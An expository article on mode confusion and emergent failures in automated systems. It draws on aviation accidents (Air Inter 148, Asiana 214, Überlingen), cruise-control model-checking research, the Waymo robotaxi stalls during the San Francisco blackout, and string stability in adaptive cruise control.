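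Some pilots also failed to use knowledge they had. Three of those who got the aborted take-off wrong could explain afterwards how the autothrottle worked. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, and a written exam would probably not detect it.

The experiment was too small to show how widespread these gaps were. Even if the 20 pilots had been a random sample, a result of 16 out of 20 would fit a true share anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. But they were volunteers, and the researchers had chosen situations they expected to cause trouble. The pilots also described the aborted take-off instead of performing it, so some might have left out a step they would have carried out from habit. Without a comparison group in older cockpits, the experiment can't show whether the new automation made flying more or less safe overall. But it does show that experienced pilots could be competent in daily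 work and still have serious gaps in their understanding.

### Air Inter 148: an angle or a rate?

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while descending towards Strasbourg. Eighty-seven of the 96 people on board died. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) centres on the aircraft's descent rate, which was about 3,300 feet per minute when the approach required about 800, and which the crew did not correct.

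The A320's pilots used the same knob and small window to set a descent in either of two modes. One held an angle, the other held a vertical speed, and a separate button switched between them. The two settings looked similar in the window. According to the FAA's account, *Airbus A320-111*, an angle of 3.3 degrees, which was correct for this approach, appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33".

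The investigators could not establish with certainty why the rate of descent was so high. According to *Facts Established by the Investigation*, a chapter of the official report, the autopilot was "almost certainly" holding a vertical speed, and the crew did not change that setting between the final turn and the crash. The aircraft had no known failures. In the chapter *Direct Causes of the Accident*, the investigators considered it "quite probable" that the crew had either misunderstood the mode, because they forgot to change it or tried to and failed, or set the wrong number. They considered a fault in the control unit "very improbable", but could not exclude it.

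They reached this judgment by elimination. They drew a tree of possible causes, divided each branch in two until they could assess each possibility, and removed those that conflicted with the flight recordings, the wreckage or other evidence. They also had a plausible explanation for the mistake. A pilot could start the descent by turning and pulling the knob, but choosing the mode was a separate step, using a button some distance away. People under pressure tend to skip steps that don't seem essential, and this crew was suddenly very busy because the controller's directions had left the aircraft to one side of the approach path.

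The pilots had other chances to notice the steep descent. Their vertical speed indicator should have turned amber about 40 seconds before impact, but both were concentrating on lining up with the runway. They omitted many of the checks they should have called out to each other. Both were fairly new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it. Their training taught them to confirm selections on the main display, but it did not show the descent value they had selected. The aircraft also lacked a ground proximity warning system, whose alarm might have saved them whatever the reason for the descent.

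French authorities quickly warned airlines that crews could confuse the two modes. The Commission of Investigation recommended a clearer display, and later versions showed the vertical speed in full, as "-3300". The investigators considered this confusion a probable cause but had not proved it. Changing the display was still reasonable because the change was modest and another such mistake could be catastrophic.

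### Asiana 214: the autothrottle that stopped controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, describes an approach in good weather on which the aircraft was initially too high. The captain at the controls, who was still learning to fly the 777, selected a mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. But he had already set the autopilot's target altitude to 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing and climb. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb.

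The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control the aircraft's speed. He, the instructor beside him and a third pilot on the jump seat all missed the change. By 500 feet the aircraft had slowed to its proper approach speed of 137 knots, and it kept slowing because the engines were idling. The crew did not try to climb away until the aircraft was below 100 feet, which was too late.

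Another mode change could have prevented the crash. The 777 has two flight directors, one for each pilot, which show on the displays how to steer. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of switching both off for a visual approach and then switching one back on. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) explains that the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed if both had been off at the same moment. On this flight, the two were never off together. Whether the autothrottle would maintain a safe speed therefore depended on the order in which the pilots pressed two switches that appear unrelated to the engines.

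The sequence of modes and speeds is well established, but the captain's thinking is less certain because the evidence for it comes mainly from interviews after the crash. According to two of the investigators, William Bramble and Roger Cox, the captain believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling the speed after he moved the levers, and that it would activate by itself if the aircraft became too slow (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*). The 777 had an automatic activation feature, but it did not work in HOLD. The investigators found that other Asiana pilots had similar gaps in their understanding, which makes his account more credible.

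He had therefore made both kinds of mistake, failing to notice that the autothrottle was in HOLD and misunderstanding what it would do in that mode. Even if he had read HOLD on the display, he might have been no more alarmed if he still believed the automatic protection would work. A ground instructor told the NTSB that he had warned this captain's class about the exception. If so, the warning was not enough to make him remember it under pressure, much as Sarter and Woods would have predicted.

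The instructor didn't notice the low speed for about 17 seconds, and the captain didn't notice it for at least 24. The investigators had to infer why, and they pointed to workload, fatigue and the belief that the automation was controlling the speed. This explanation fits the research on complacency, but a flight recorder can't confirm what the pilots were paying attention to.

The parties disagreed about how much the design was to blame. The NTSB named the crew's handling of the approach as the probable cause. It listed the complexity of the automation, and its poor description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, as contributing factors. Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that the autothrottle should have continued to protect it. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about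 the problem. Cox explained that HOLD let pilots adjust the power briefly without disengaging the autothrottle, as they had to in older models. But the autothrottle did not protect the speed while in HOLD, so a pilot who did not know this lost that protection when he thought he was correcting a problem.

### The same trap in partly automated cars

Cars have far fewer modes than airliners, but most drivers get no formal training in them and have no second pilot to catch a mistake. In many Level 2 cars, the steering assistance switches off when the camera can no longer detect the lane markings, while adaptive cruise control stays on, a partial loss of automation like the one in HOLD. The car still keeps its speed and its distance from the car in front, so little seems to have changed until the road bends.

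Controls also differ between cars. A firm turn of the wheel cancels only the steering assistance in some models, but also cancels the cruise control in others. A driver who changes cars can therefore carry over the wrong mental model, like the 737-300 pilots with their three versions of the software. Software updates can cause the same problem in the same car.

Mica Endsley, who has studied out-of-the-loop operators in the laboratory, drove a Tesla Model S for six months and recorded her experiences with its partial automation. *Autonomous Driving Systems* (2017) describes mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes among the problems that drivers may face. Her experience confirms that mode confusion can arise in ordinary driving, but one driver's record can't show how common it is. An expert may also notice moments of confusion that most drivers would quickly forget.

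The frequency of mode confusion is hard to measure because a car can log which mode is on but not which mode the driver believes is on. Researchers can ask, but the driver may then check the display before answering. Sarter and Woods had the same difficulty with pilots, and preferred to build events into a flight that pilots would handle differently depending on which mode they believed was on. That is much harder to do safely in traffic. Accident statistics are a poor substitute because they miss cases in which a driver realises in time that the steering assistance is off and takes over the steering.

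## Can mode confusion be found before a system enters service?

Engineers can look for some kinds of mode confusion while a system is still being designed. They write down the rules the machine follows and what an operator is likely to believe about those rules, then have a computer search for situations in which the machine would behave differently from what the operator expects. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, showed how this works on part of an autopilot.

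### Comparing two state machines

A state is a condition a device can be in, such as holding a set speed. A transition is a change from one state to another in response to an event, such as a button press. A state machine describes all of a device's states and the transitions between them.

Engineers can write the operator's mental model as a state machine too. It usually has fewer states than the device, because people leave out details they don't need. This is often harmless. For example, a driver can use an automatic gearbox without knowing when it changes gear. Leaving out details becomes a problem if some sequence of events puts the device in a state where it does something the operator doesn't expect.

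Model checking automatically searches every state a system can reach. To find mode confusion, the software runs the two state machines side by side, gives them the same events in every possible order, and reports any sequence after which they no longer match. Test pilots in a simulator behave more like real pilots than a state machine does, but they have time to try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby argued from experience with computer hardware that a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more faults than a partial test of the real system.

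### A worked example: cruise control on an exit ramp

Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe an incident in which Degani was driving on a rainy night and set his cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles, by which time he had forgotten the setting. He then took an exit ramp and lifted his foot to slow down. When the car's speed fell just below 40, the cruise control came back on and the car surged towards a busy intersection. Degani lost control of the car, but no other cars were there.

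A simplified version of this cruise control has three states. In Manual, the driver controls the speed. In Holding, the car keeps to the set speed. In Overridden, the driver is going faster than the set speed by pressing the accelerator. The rules are:

- Setting a speed always leads to Holding.
- Braking always leads to Manual.
- Pressing the accelerator changes Holding to Overridden.
- Slowing to the set speed changes Overridden back to Holding.

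Any other event leaves the state as it was. The driver's model has only two states, "I control the speed" and "the car controls the speed". The driver believes that setting a speed hands control to the car, and that pressing either pedal takes it back until they set a speed again. The driver's model matches the car's actual state when the car is in Holding and the driver thinks the car controls the speed, or when the car is in either of its other states and the driver thinks they control it.

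| Event | Device | Driver's model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Manual | I control the speed |
| Driver sets 40 mph | Holding | The car controls the speed |
| Driver presses the accelerator | Overridden | I control the speed |
| Driver lifts off and the car slows to 40 | Holding | I control the speed |

The device and driver states disagree after the third event. Three device states and two driver states make six possible pairs. The search can reach four of them, and only the pair in the last row is a disagreement.

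One way to remove it is to make the accelerator cancel cruise control, as the brake does. The Overridden state then disappears, and the two machines match after every event. But a driver who speeds up briefly to overtake has to switch cruise control back on afterwards.

Another solution is a light that stays on in both Holding and Overridden. A driver who checks it before lifting off the accelerator will know that the car will hold its set speed. Degani's car had no such light. Andre and Degani point out that even a driver who understood the system perfectly would have had to remember whether a speed was still set, because the controls did not show it. The light helps only drivers who look at it and know what it means.

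### Palmer's altitude-capture case

Rushby took his example from a NASA study in which Everett Palmer observed 22 airline crews flying two-hour missions in simulators. One crew had to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain armed "altitude capture", which makes the autopilot level off at the selected altitude. As the aircraft neared that altitude, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode that levels off smoothly, which disarmed the capture function.

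A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. Earlier in the climb, this would have changed only the rate, but now it took the autopilot out of its levelling-off mode. Because capture was no longer armed, nothing was left to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed its assigned altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. Capture had armed correctly, but the only warning that it was no longer armed was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from a small window.

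In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) give the pilot a plausible model of the autopilot with three states: capture is off, capture is on, or the aircraft is holding its altitude. The autopilot itself has four states, because the pilot's "capture is on" covers both waiting to reach the altitude and levelling off. Changing the rate of climb is safe during the wait but cancels the capture during levelling off.

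Rushby modeled both machines in Murphi, a search program from Stanford University. The program found Palmer's sequence in 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer. Rushby then tested a series of repairs.

| Design | Disagreement found |
|---|---|
| Original | Changing the climb while levelling off cancels the capture |
| Capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude | Pressing "altitude hold" disarms capture, but the pilot thinks it is still armed |
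| "Altitude hold" only suspends capture | Pressing the capture button again while levelling off disarms capture, but the aircraft still levels off |
| The capture button does nothing while levelling off | None |

The first repair came from Palmer and Nancy Leveson, who later developed the hazard-analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis. They had found the original problem by examining the autopilot's rules by hand. They warned that their repair might have side effects but did not report the one found with Murphi.

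The last repair is less complete than it appears in the table. In Rushby's description, the rule that disables the button also stops the pilot's model from changing. He therefore assumed that the pilot knows the button won't work at that moment. A pilot who doesn't know this could press it and believe the capture is off.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that could reverse the pilot's belief about the capture at any time. The search then found many disagreements. He next added a light that showed when capture was armed and assumed that the pilot checked it before every action. With these changes, the pilot's belief was correct after every action, although it could still be wrong between actions.

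Rushby did not know whether his rules matched the real autopilot, and he already knew of the surprise he was looking for. The case therefore does not show how many unknown problems the method would find in a full cockpit. The two further surprises are better evidence that it can find such problems, because he found them in repairs that had seemed reasonable.

### What an adequate interface has to show

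No display can show everything happening inside a machine, so designers group several internal states under one label. Degani and Michael Heymann worked out when this is safe. Their conditions for an adequate interface rule out three situations:

- The user expects the machine to be in one mode, and it is in another. This happened on the exit ramp.
- An action is available that the user doesn't know about, or that has an effect the user doesn't know about. Some of Sarter and Woods's pilots knew no way to leave approach mode, for example.
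- The user expects an action to work, and the machine blocks it.

*Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* (Eom and Lee, 2015) gives an example of the third situation. Some cars use the word "standby" both when the driver has just switched on adaptive cruise control and when the driver has cancelled it by braking. The resume button restarts cruise control only in the second case. A driver who presses it in the first case may wrongly expect the car to slow down when another vehicle cuts in.

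A designer can solve this by giving the two states different labels or by changing the machine so that the distinction disappears. Eom and Lee tried both. One design had five modes and gave a separate label to each state that responded differently to the driver. The other removed some of the states, leaving only off, cancelled and active. Both designs passed Eom and Lee's formal test, but a conventional four-mode design failed it.

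Forty drivers with little experience of cruise control used all three designs in a simulator. After each of ten events, such as a car cutting in, the experimenter covered the display and asked which mode the system was in, then uncovered it and asked again. Across both sets of answers, drivers were wrong 13 per cent of the time with the five-mode design, 12 per cent with the conventional four-mode design and 3 per cent with the three-mode design. All 40 preferred the three-mode design.

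The five-mode design was therefore formally correct but no better in use than the design it was meant to improve. Some drivers never understood the difference between the modes, and the display used similar colours for two of them. Looking at the display made people more likely to mistake "armed" for "cancelled".

The three-mode design probably improved safety less than the fall in errors from 12 to 3 per cent suggests. Drivers had fewer wrong answers to choose from, and the most dangerous mistake, believing that cruise control was active when it wasn't, was no less common than with the conventional design. With the display covered, drivers made this mistake in 13 of 400 answers with three modes, 12 with four and 20 with five. About half of the improvement over the conventional design came from drivers no longer confusing one inactive mode with another, and the other half from drivers less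 often thinking that cruise control was inactive when it was active. Both changes are useful, since a driver who makes either mistake may press the wrong button.

### Ambiguities in a cruise control standard

Engineers can also apply model checking to a published standard before anyone has built a product from it. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, examined ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control. They found 23 transitions that violated determinism, the requirement that the same conditions always lead to the same next mode. They also found that 52 transitions violated at least one property about what the driver can tell from the interface.

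Their full paper, *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, checks four properties and reports 116 violations.

| Property | What it requires | Violations | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same mode, inputs and internal values lead to the same next mode | 46 | 24 |
| Consistent behaviour | The same holds when only the values the driver can see are the same | 38 | 12 |
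| Operator authority | The same mode and driver input lead to the same next mode | 8 | 8 |
| Direct mode changes only | The mode changes only when the driver does something | 24 | 18 |

To test determinism, Byrnes and Sturton ran two copies of the system and searched for a case that broke this rule:

(*m*₁ = *m*₂) ∧ (*u*₁ = *u*₂) ∧ (*e*₁ = *e*₂) ∧ (*v*₁ = *v*₂) → (*m*₁′ = *m*₂′)

Here *m* is the mode, *u* the driver's input, *e* the input from the road, *v* the system's internal values and *m*′ the next mode. Under the rule, if everything about the two copies is the same now, their next modes must be the same.

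Byrnes and Sturton traced the violations to seven ambiguities. For instance, the standard does not specify what happens if the driver presses cancel just as the car in front slows down, so one manufacturer's car could go into standby while another's kept following the car ahead. They propose that system errors should take priority, then the driver's inputs, then everything else. They would rely on the display to handle three of the ambiguities, including one about a timer that switches a stopped car from "hold" to standby without any action by the driver.

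To decide which violations could be dangerous, the researchers simulated a driver who acts on the wrong mode and corrects the mistake 1.5 seconds later, with one car in front and another behind. They called a violation dangerous if the driver's confusion led to a crash from some starting conditions that would otherwise have been safe. The cars started only 4.5 metres apart and could be travelling at up to 40 metres per second, so even a small mistake could cause a crash. The 62 dangerous violations are therefore problems for engineers to examine, not a prediction of accidents.

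Some violations are also unavoidable in a useful product. Adaptive cruise control has to change mode by itself when it comes up behind slower traffic, which violates the last property. But this approach has an important advantage over Rushby's in that analysts can search for violations without guessing what a particular driver believes. If identical conditions can lead to different modes, no mental model can predict which mode the system will enter.

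### What the models leave out

Rushby's method requires a model of the operator's mental model. He suggested drawing it from training manuals, expert advice or simple expectations, such as that pressing a button twice undoes the first press. A model drawn from a manual represents what operators are supposed to believe, which may differ from what they actually believe. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that many drivers misjudge their vehicle's automation.

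Rushby's defence was that he was looking for bad designs, not trying to describe an individual's mind. A design that conflicts with a plausible belief deserves attention even if only some operators hold that belief, so it makes sense to act on a conflict that the search finds. Finding no conflict is much less reassuring, because operators with other beliefs might still be surprised.

Engineers can repeat the search with several mental models. Rushby suggested testing a mental model of one aircraft against the design of another, which could show what pilots need to learn when they move from one to the other. The AAA Foundation's *Drivers' Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* proposes a less mathematical method, in which analysts go through a diagram of the system and list the mistakes a driver could make at each transition.

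Attention is harder to represent. Rushby acknowledged that his method leaves out excessive demands on attention and difficulty in recalling the right mental model. The forgetful pilot in his model always checks the light, but some of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied took several minutes to notice that symbols had vanished from their display.

Some researchers have added more human limitations to their models, such as fatigue in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2013). In that model, a small gap between cars was safe if the driver was not too tired and used a game pad, but even a large gap was unsafe if the driver was tired and could use only speech. These results depend on the assumed effects of fatigue, which researchers have to measure in people. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, by Bolton, Zheng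 and Kang, estimates how likely human errors are, since an ordinary search shows only that a sequence of events is possible.

The number of states can also grow too large to search. Every extra on/off setting can double it, so 30 settings allow more than a billion combinations. Rushby's examples had between 7 and 14 states. Programs of the time could routinely handle tens of millions, but a complete cockpit can exceed any such limit. Engineers therefore simplify, for instance by recording whether an aircraft is near its target altitude rather than its exact height. The simplified model may allow physically impossible sequences, and people have to sort these false alarms from real problems. It also omits timing, so it can't show whether a pilot has ten seconds or a tenth of a second to notice a change. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh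 and Rushby, 2013) combines the search with a simulation that includes time.

### New tools and the position of regulators

Building the models used to require specialists, but AI is making it easier. *PAT-Agent* (2025) presents a system that turns plain-language descriptions into models and repairs them when a check fails. One of its examples is a car with a driver, key, door and motor. In *UPPAAi* (2026), an engineer new to this kind of modelling used Anthropic's Claude to produce a verified model of a network of cash machines from scratch. Claude also helped debug a lane-change model that the researchers had repeatedly failed to fix.

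These tools could make it practical to check every software update. However, a repair that makes the model pass the check is useful only if the model still matches the real machine, or if engineers make the same change to the machine. Even with easier modelling, finding out what operators believe still requires interviews and experiments.

No major aviation or road safety regulator appears to require manufacturers to compare a design with a model of its operator's beliefs. American rules for large airliners require cockpit equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously, and the FAA accepts formal methods, a family of mathematical techniques that includes model checking, as evidence that aircraft software meets its requirements. Software can meet all its requirements and still surprise a pilot if the behavior they call for is confusing. A manufacturer could offer a comparison like Rushby's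 as supporting evidence, but the regulator would have to judge whether the pilot in the model was enough like the pilots who would fly the aircraft.

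## How do whole systems behave in ways no part was designed to?

Rushby's model checking compares one machine with one operator. A robotaxi fleet has hundreds of machines that share a small group of operators, and pilots in busy airspace take instructions from a controller as well as from their own equipment. In systems like these, emergent behaviour can cause harm even when each part works roughly as its designers intended.

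In *Emerging challenges in cognitive ergonomics* (2001), Lee expected automation to develop into groups of hundreds of interacting agents, meaning robots or programs that act on their own. He thought people would find it hard to predict a group's behaviour from that of a single agent. An operator would have to watch both the group and its members, and could miss a problem with one while attending to the other. Lee had in mind swarms of small robots that organise themselves as bees and ants do. A blackout in San Francisco showed how strongly robotaxis can affect one another, even though nobody designed them to work this way.

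### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo was running hundreds of driverless cars in the city, and some of them stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes and stayed there.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said the answer usually comes promptly. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post published days after the blackout, the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had just begun operating, and they had worked well in smaller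 outages.

According to Waymo, the first traffic lights failed at about noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm, the company began to recall some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above usual, and the assistants fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer stood at the junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

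Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that, under the commission's definition, the car could not end without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars.

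Waymo also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The cars handled most of these well. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark lights, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop, and Waymo pointed out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The 96 per cent figure includes any car that eventually drove on, whether it had waited two minutes or an hour, so it doesn't show how long the cars were stopped. Waymo left the length of the stops out of its public filing, and its representatives declined to tell city supervisors how long the cars had blocked traffic. According to the city, Waymo's detailed reports to the commission include the length of the stops, but the city can't see them because Waymo claims they are confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*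 reported that the company had at first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret.

### The city's account

San Francisco's emergency and transport agencies described a more serious disruption. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to a fire and held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes.

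Emergency dispatchers received about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day, and they also had to make 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. First responders recorded at least four incidents in which they moved stranded cars themselves, but Waymo knew of only two.

The reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips but didn't clear the junctions, and cars on their way to a depot or a parking place probably had to pass more dark traffic lights. Earlier, at about 2:20 pm, firefighters at the burning substation had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews. That car may have stopped because of the fire rather than a dark traffic light, so the surge in requests may not explain every blockage.

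The agencies acknowledged that their records could not separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the blackout. People were more likely to notice and report a stopped robotaxi when the streets were jammed, but the agencies thought their staff had been too busy to record many incidents. The figures can't establish how much of the congestion Waymo caused, but the delays to the ambulance and the fire crews are well documented.

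Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent failure in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars had problems. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspected that the company had no good way to sort and assign requests once there were more than its assistants could handle. He had also seen pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff may have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

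Smith wrote before the cause was clear, and he also considered that the cars might have lost wireless communication or rejected the assistants' advice. Waymo's later account supports the backlog explanation.

The company called the blackout a novel challenge and told the commission that the event raised no safety issue for new rules to address. The city's agencies replied that more power failures and earthquakes are certain. The agencies have the better argument, because the backlog was predictable from simple arithmetic.

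### Why a safeguard for one car can fail for a fleet

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so the figures below are invented for illustration.

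Suppose 1,000 cars share 12 assistants, and each request takes an assistant one minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request every two hours. Those 500 requests an hour take 500 minutes of work, which keeps about eight assistants busy. The other four are free, so a car seldom waits long.

In a blackout, each moving car meets one dark light after another and sends four requests an hour. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would send 4,000 requests an hour, but 12 assistants can answer only 720. The backlog grows until so many cars have stopped that the rest send no more than 720 requests an hour between them. If *r* is the number of requests that each moving car sends per hour, the number of cars that can keep moving is:

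*M* = 720 / *r*

With four requests per hour, *M* is 180, and the other 820 cars are waiting. The assistants answer 720 of them each hour, so the average wait is 820/720 hours, or about 68 minutes.

| Requests per moving car per hour | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 992 | About 8 | About 1 minute |
| 1 | 720 | 280 | 23 minutes |
| 2 | 360 | 640 | 53 minutes |
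| 4 | 180 | 820 | 68 minutes |

The assistants can cope until requests reach about 0.7 per car per hour, and then cars abruptly begin to pile up. If the rate jumps from 0.5 to 4, about 400 cars are waiting within about ten minutes, which supports Koopman's view that a company has to suspend service early.

If the company had 2,000 cars and still only 12 assistants, 180 cars would still be moving, but the number waiting would rise to 1,820. A trial with 100 cars in the same blackout would produce at most 400 requests an hour, which the assistants could answer without much delay. The safeguard would therefore pass the trial but fail in the full fleet, even though the cars were the same.

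The result doesn't depend on having so few assistants. At Waymo's reported ratio of staff to cars, the 1,000 cars would have about 23 assistants, and roughly 350 cars could keep moving. The calculation leaves out that some real cars resolve their own uncertainty before an assistant answers, which shortens the backlog. It also leaves out that stopped cars block others that need no help, which makes the jam worse.

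The company in the example could hire more assistants, but it would need at least 67 to keep all its cars moving in a blackout, and most of them would have nothing to do on other days. It could instead cut the number of requests. Waymo has mostly taken this approach, by making it possible to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The alert helps staff see a problem with the whole fleet, which, as Lee warned, they can easily miss when they answer one car at a time.

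A car that crosses without a confirmation avoids the delay but loses a check on whether crossing is safe. Waymo judges that its cars no longer need this check as often, and their record at dark junctions partly supports this judgment. If Waymo is wrong, the result would be collisions rather than congestion.

Human drivers at the same unlit traffic lights don't create a shared backlog, because each decides alone when to cross. Their mistakes are more varied as a result, but a backlog at one office can't stop a thousand of them.

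### Überlingen: two safeguards that gave opposite orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft. If a collision seems likely, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

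The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from recordings.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | The crew begins to descend, and TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent, which the crew follows |
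| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports the descent to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

When the Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, then continued the descent. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

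The collision happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either safeguard would probably have prevented it if both crews had followed the same one. The aircraft met about 1,100 feet below their original height, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed well beneath it by descending as the controller asked. MiGFlug, an aviation website, quotes the investigators' finding that the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

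Tight coupling left almost no time to sort this out. The aircraft collided just 43 seconds after the controller's first instruction. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, so for most of that time the controller was directing the Tupolev without knowing what TCAS had told the Boeing to do.

This is a less pure case of emergence than the blackout, because some of the parts did not work properly. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft. He was working alone because his employer had for years tolerated one controller resting during quiet nights. But the investigators also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to MiGFlug, the TCAS guide for pilots described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, so a crew could reasonably conclude that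 the controller's instructions took priority.

There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board narrowly avoided a collision after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. Albright (2012), in *Case study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, notes that pilots under American rules were already supposed to follow TCAS in such a conflict. The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, did not cover this situation.

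According to MiGFlug, ICAO changed its rules in November 2003 so that a TCAS instruction to climb or descend takes precedence over a controller's instruction. The change required no new equipment, only a decision about which source pilots should follow. It still relies on pilots to follow TCAS within seconds while a controller is telling them to do the opposite.

### How a small disturbance grows along a line of cars

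Adaptive cruise control can cause the same kind of traffic jam as human drivers who each brake slightly harder than the driver in front. A line of cars is string unstable if a small disturbance, such as a brief slowdown by the first car, can grow as it passes back through the line, and string stable if the disturbance shrinks.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, described each car with an equation for its acceleration. Without the short delay they included for the sensors, it is:

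*a* = *k*₁(*s* − *d* − *Tv*) + *k*₂(*u* − *v*)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* the speed of the car in front and *s* the gap between them. The target gap is *T* seconds plus a fixed distance *d* that remains when the cars are stopped. The numbers *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly the system responds to an error in the gap and to a difference in speed.

Any small change in speed is a mixture of slow and fast oscillations. For each frequency *ω*, engineers can compare the size of the oscillation in one car with its size in the car ahead. If the ratio between the two is *G*(*ω*), a line of identical cars is string stable when:

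*G*(*ω*) ≤ 1 at every frequency

For the equation above, some algebra reduces this to a condition on the settings:

*k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* ≥ 2

In one of the researchers' examples, the gap is 1.5 seconds and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 0.2. The left side is 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05, so the line is unstable. The researchers also found it unstable with a sensor delay of 0.1 seconds. With the same two responses, the gap would have to be about 2.3 seconds for the line to be stable. Stronger responses would also stabilize the line, but they can make the ride less comfortable, and longer gaps leave room for fewer cars on the road.

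The researchers drove seven 2018 models from two manufacturers behind a lead car, collected data over more than 1,200 miles and fitted the equation to each model. All seven were string unstable. To check the result on a real line of cars, they had seven cars of one model use adaptive cruise control to follow a lead car. A disturbance of 6 miles per hour at the front grew to 25 by the last car, whose adaptive cruise control then switched off.

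That is an average increase of about 23 per cent from each car to the next. If the car in front slows by 6 miles per hour and the car behind slows by a little over 7, the driver behind would hardly notice the difference, and neither would someone testing a single car. But the driver at the back of the line had to take over during a sharp slowdown that had begun as a small one seven cars ahead.

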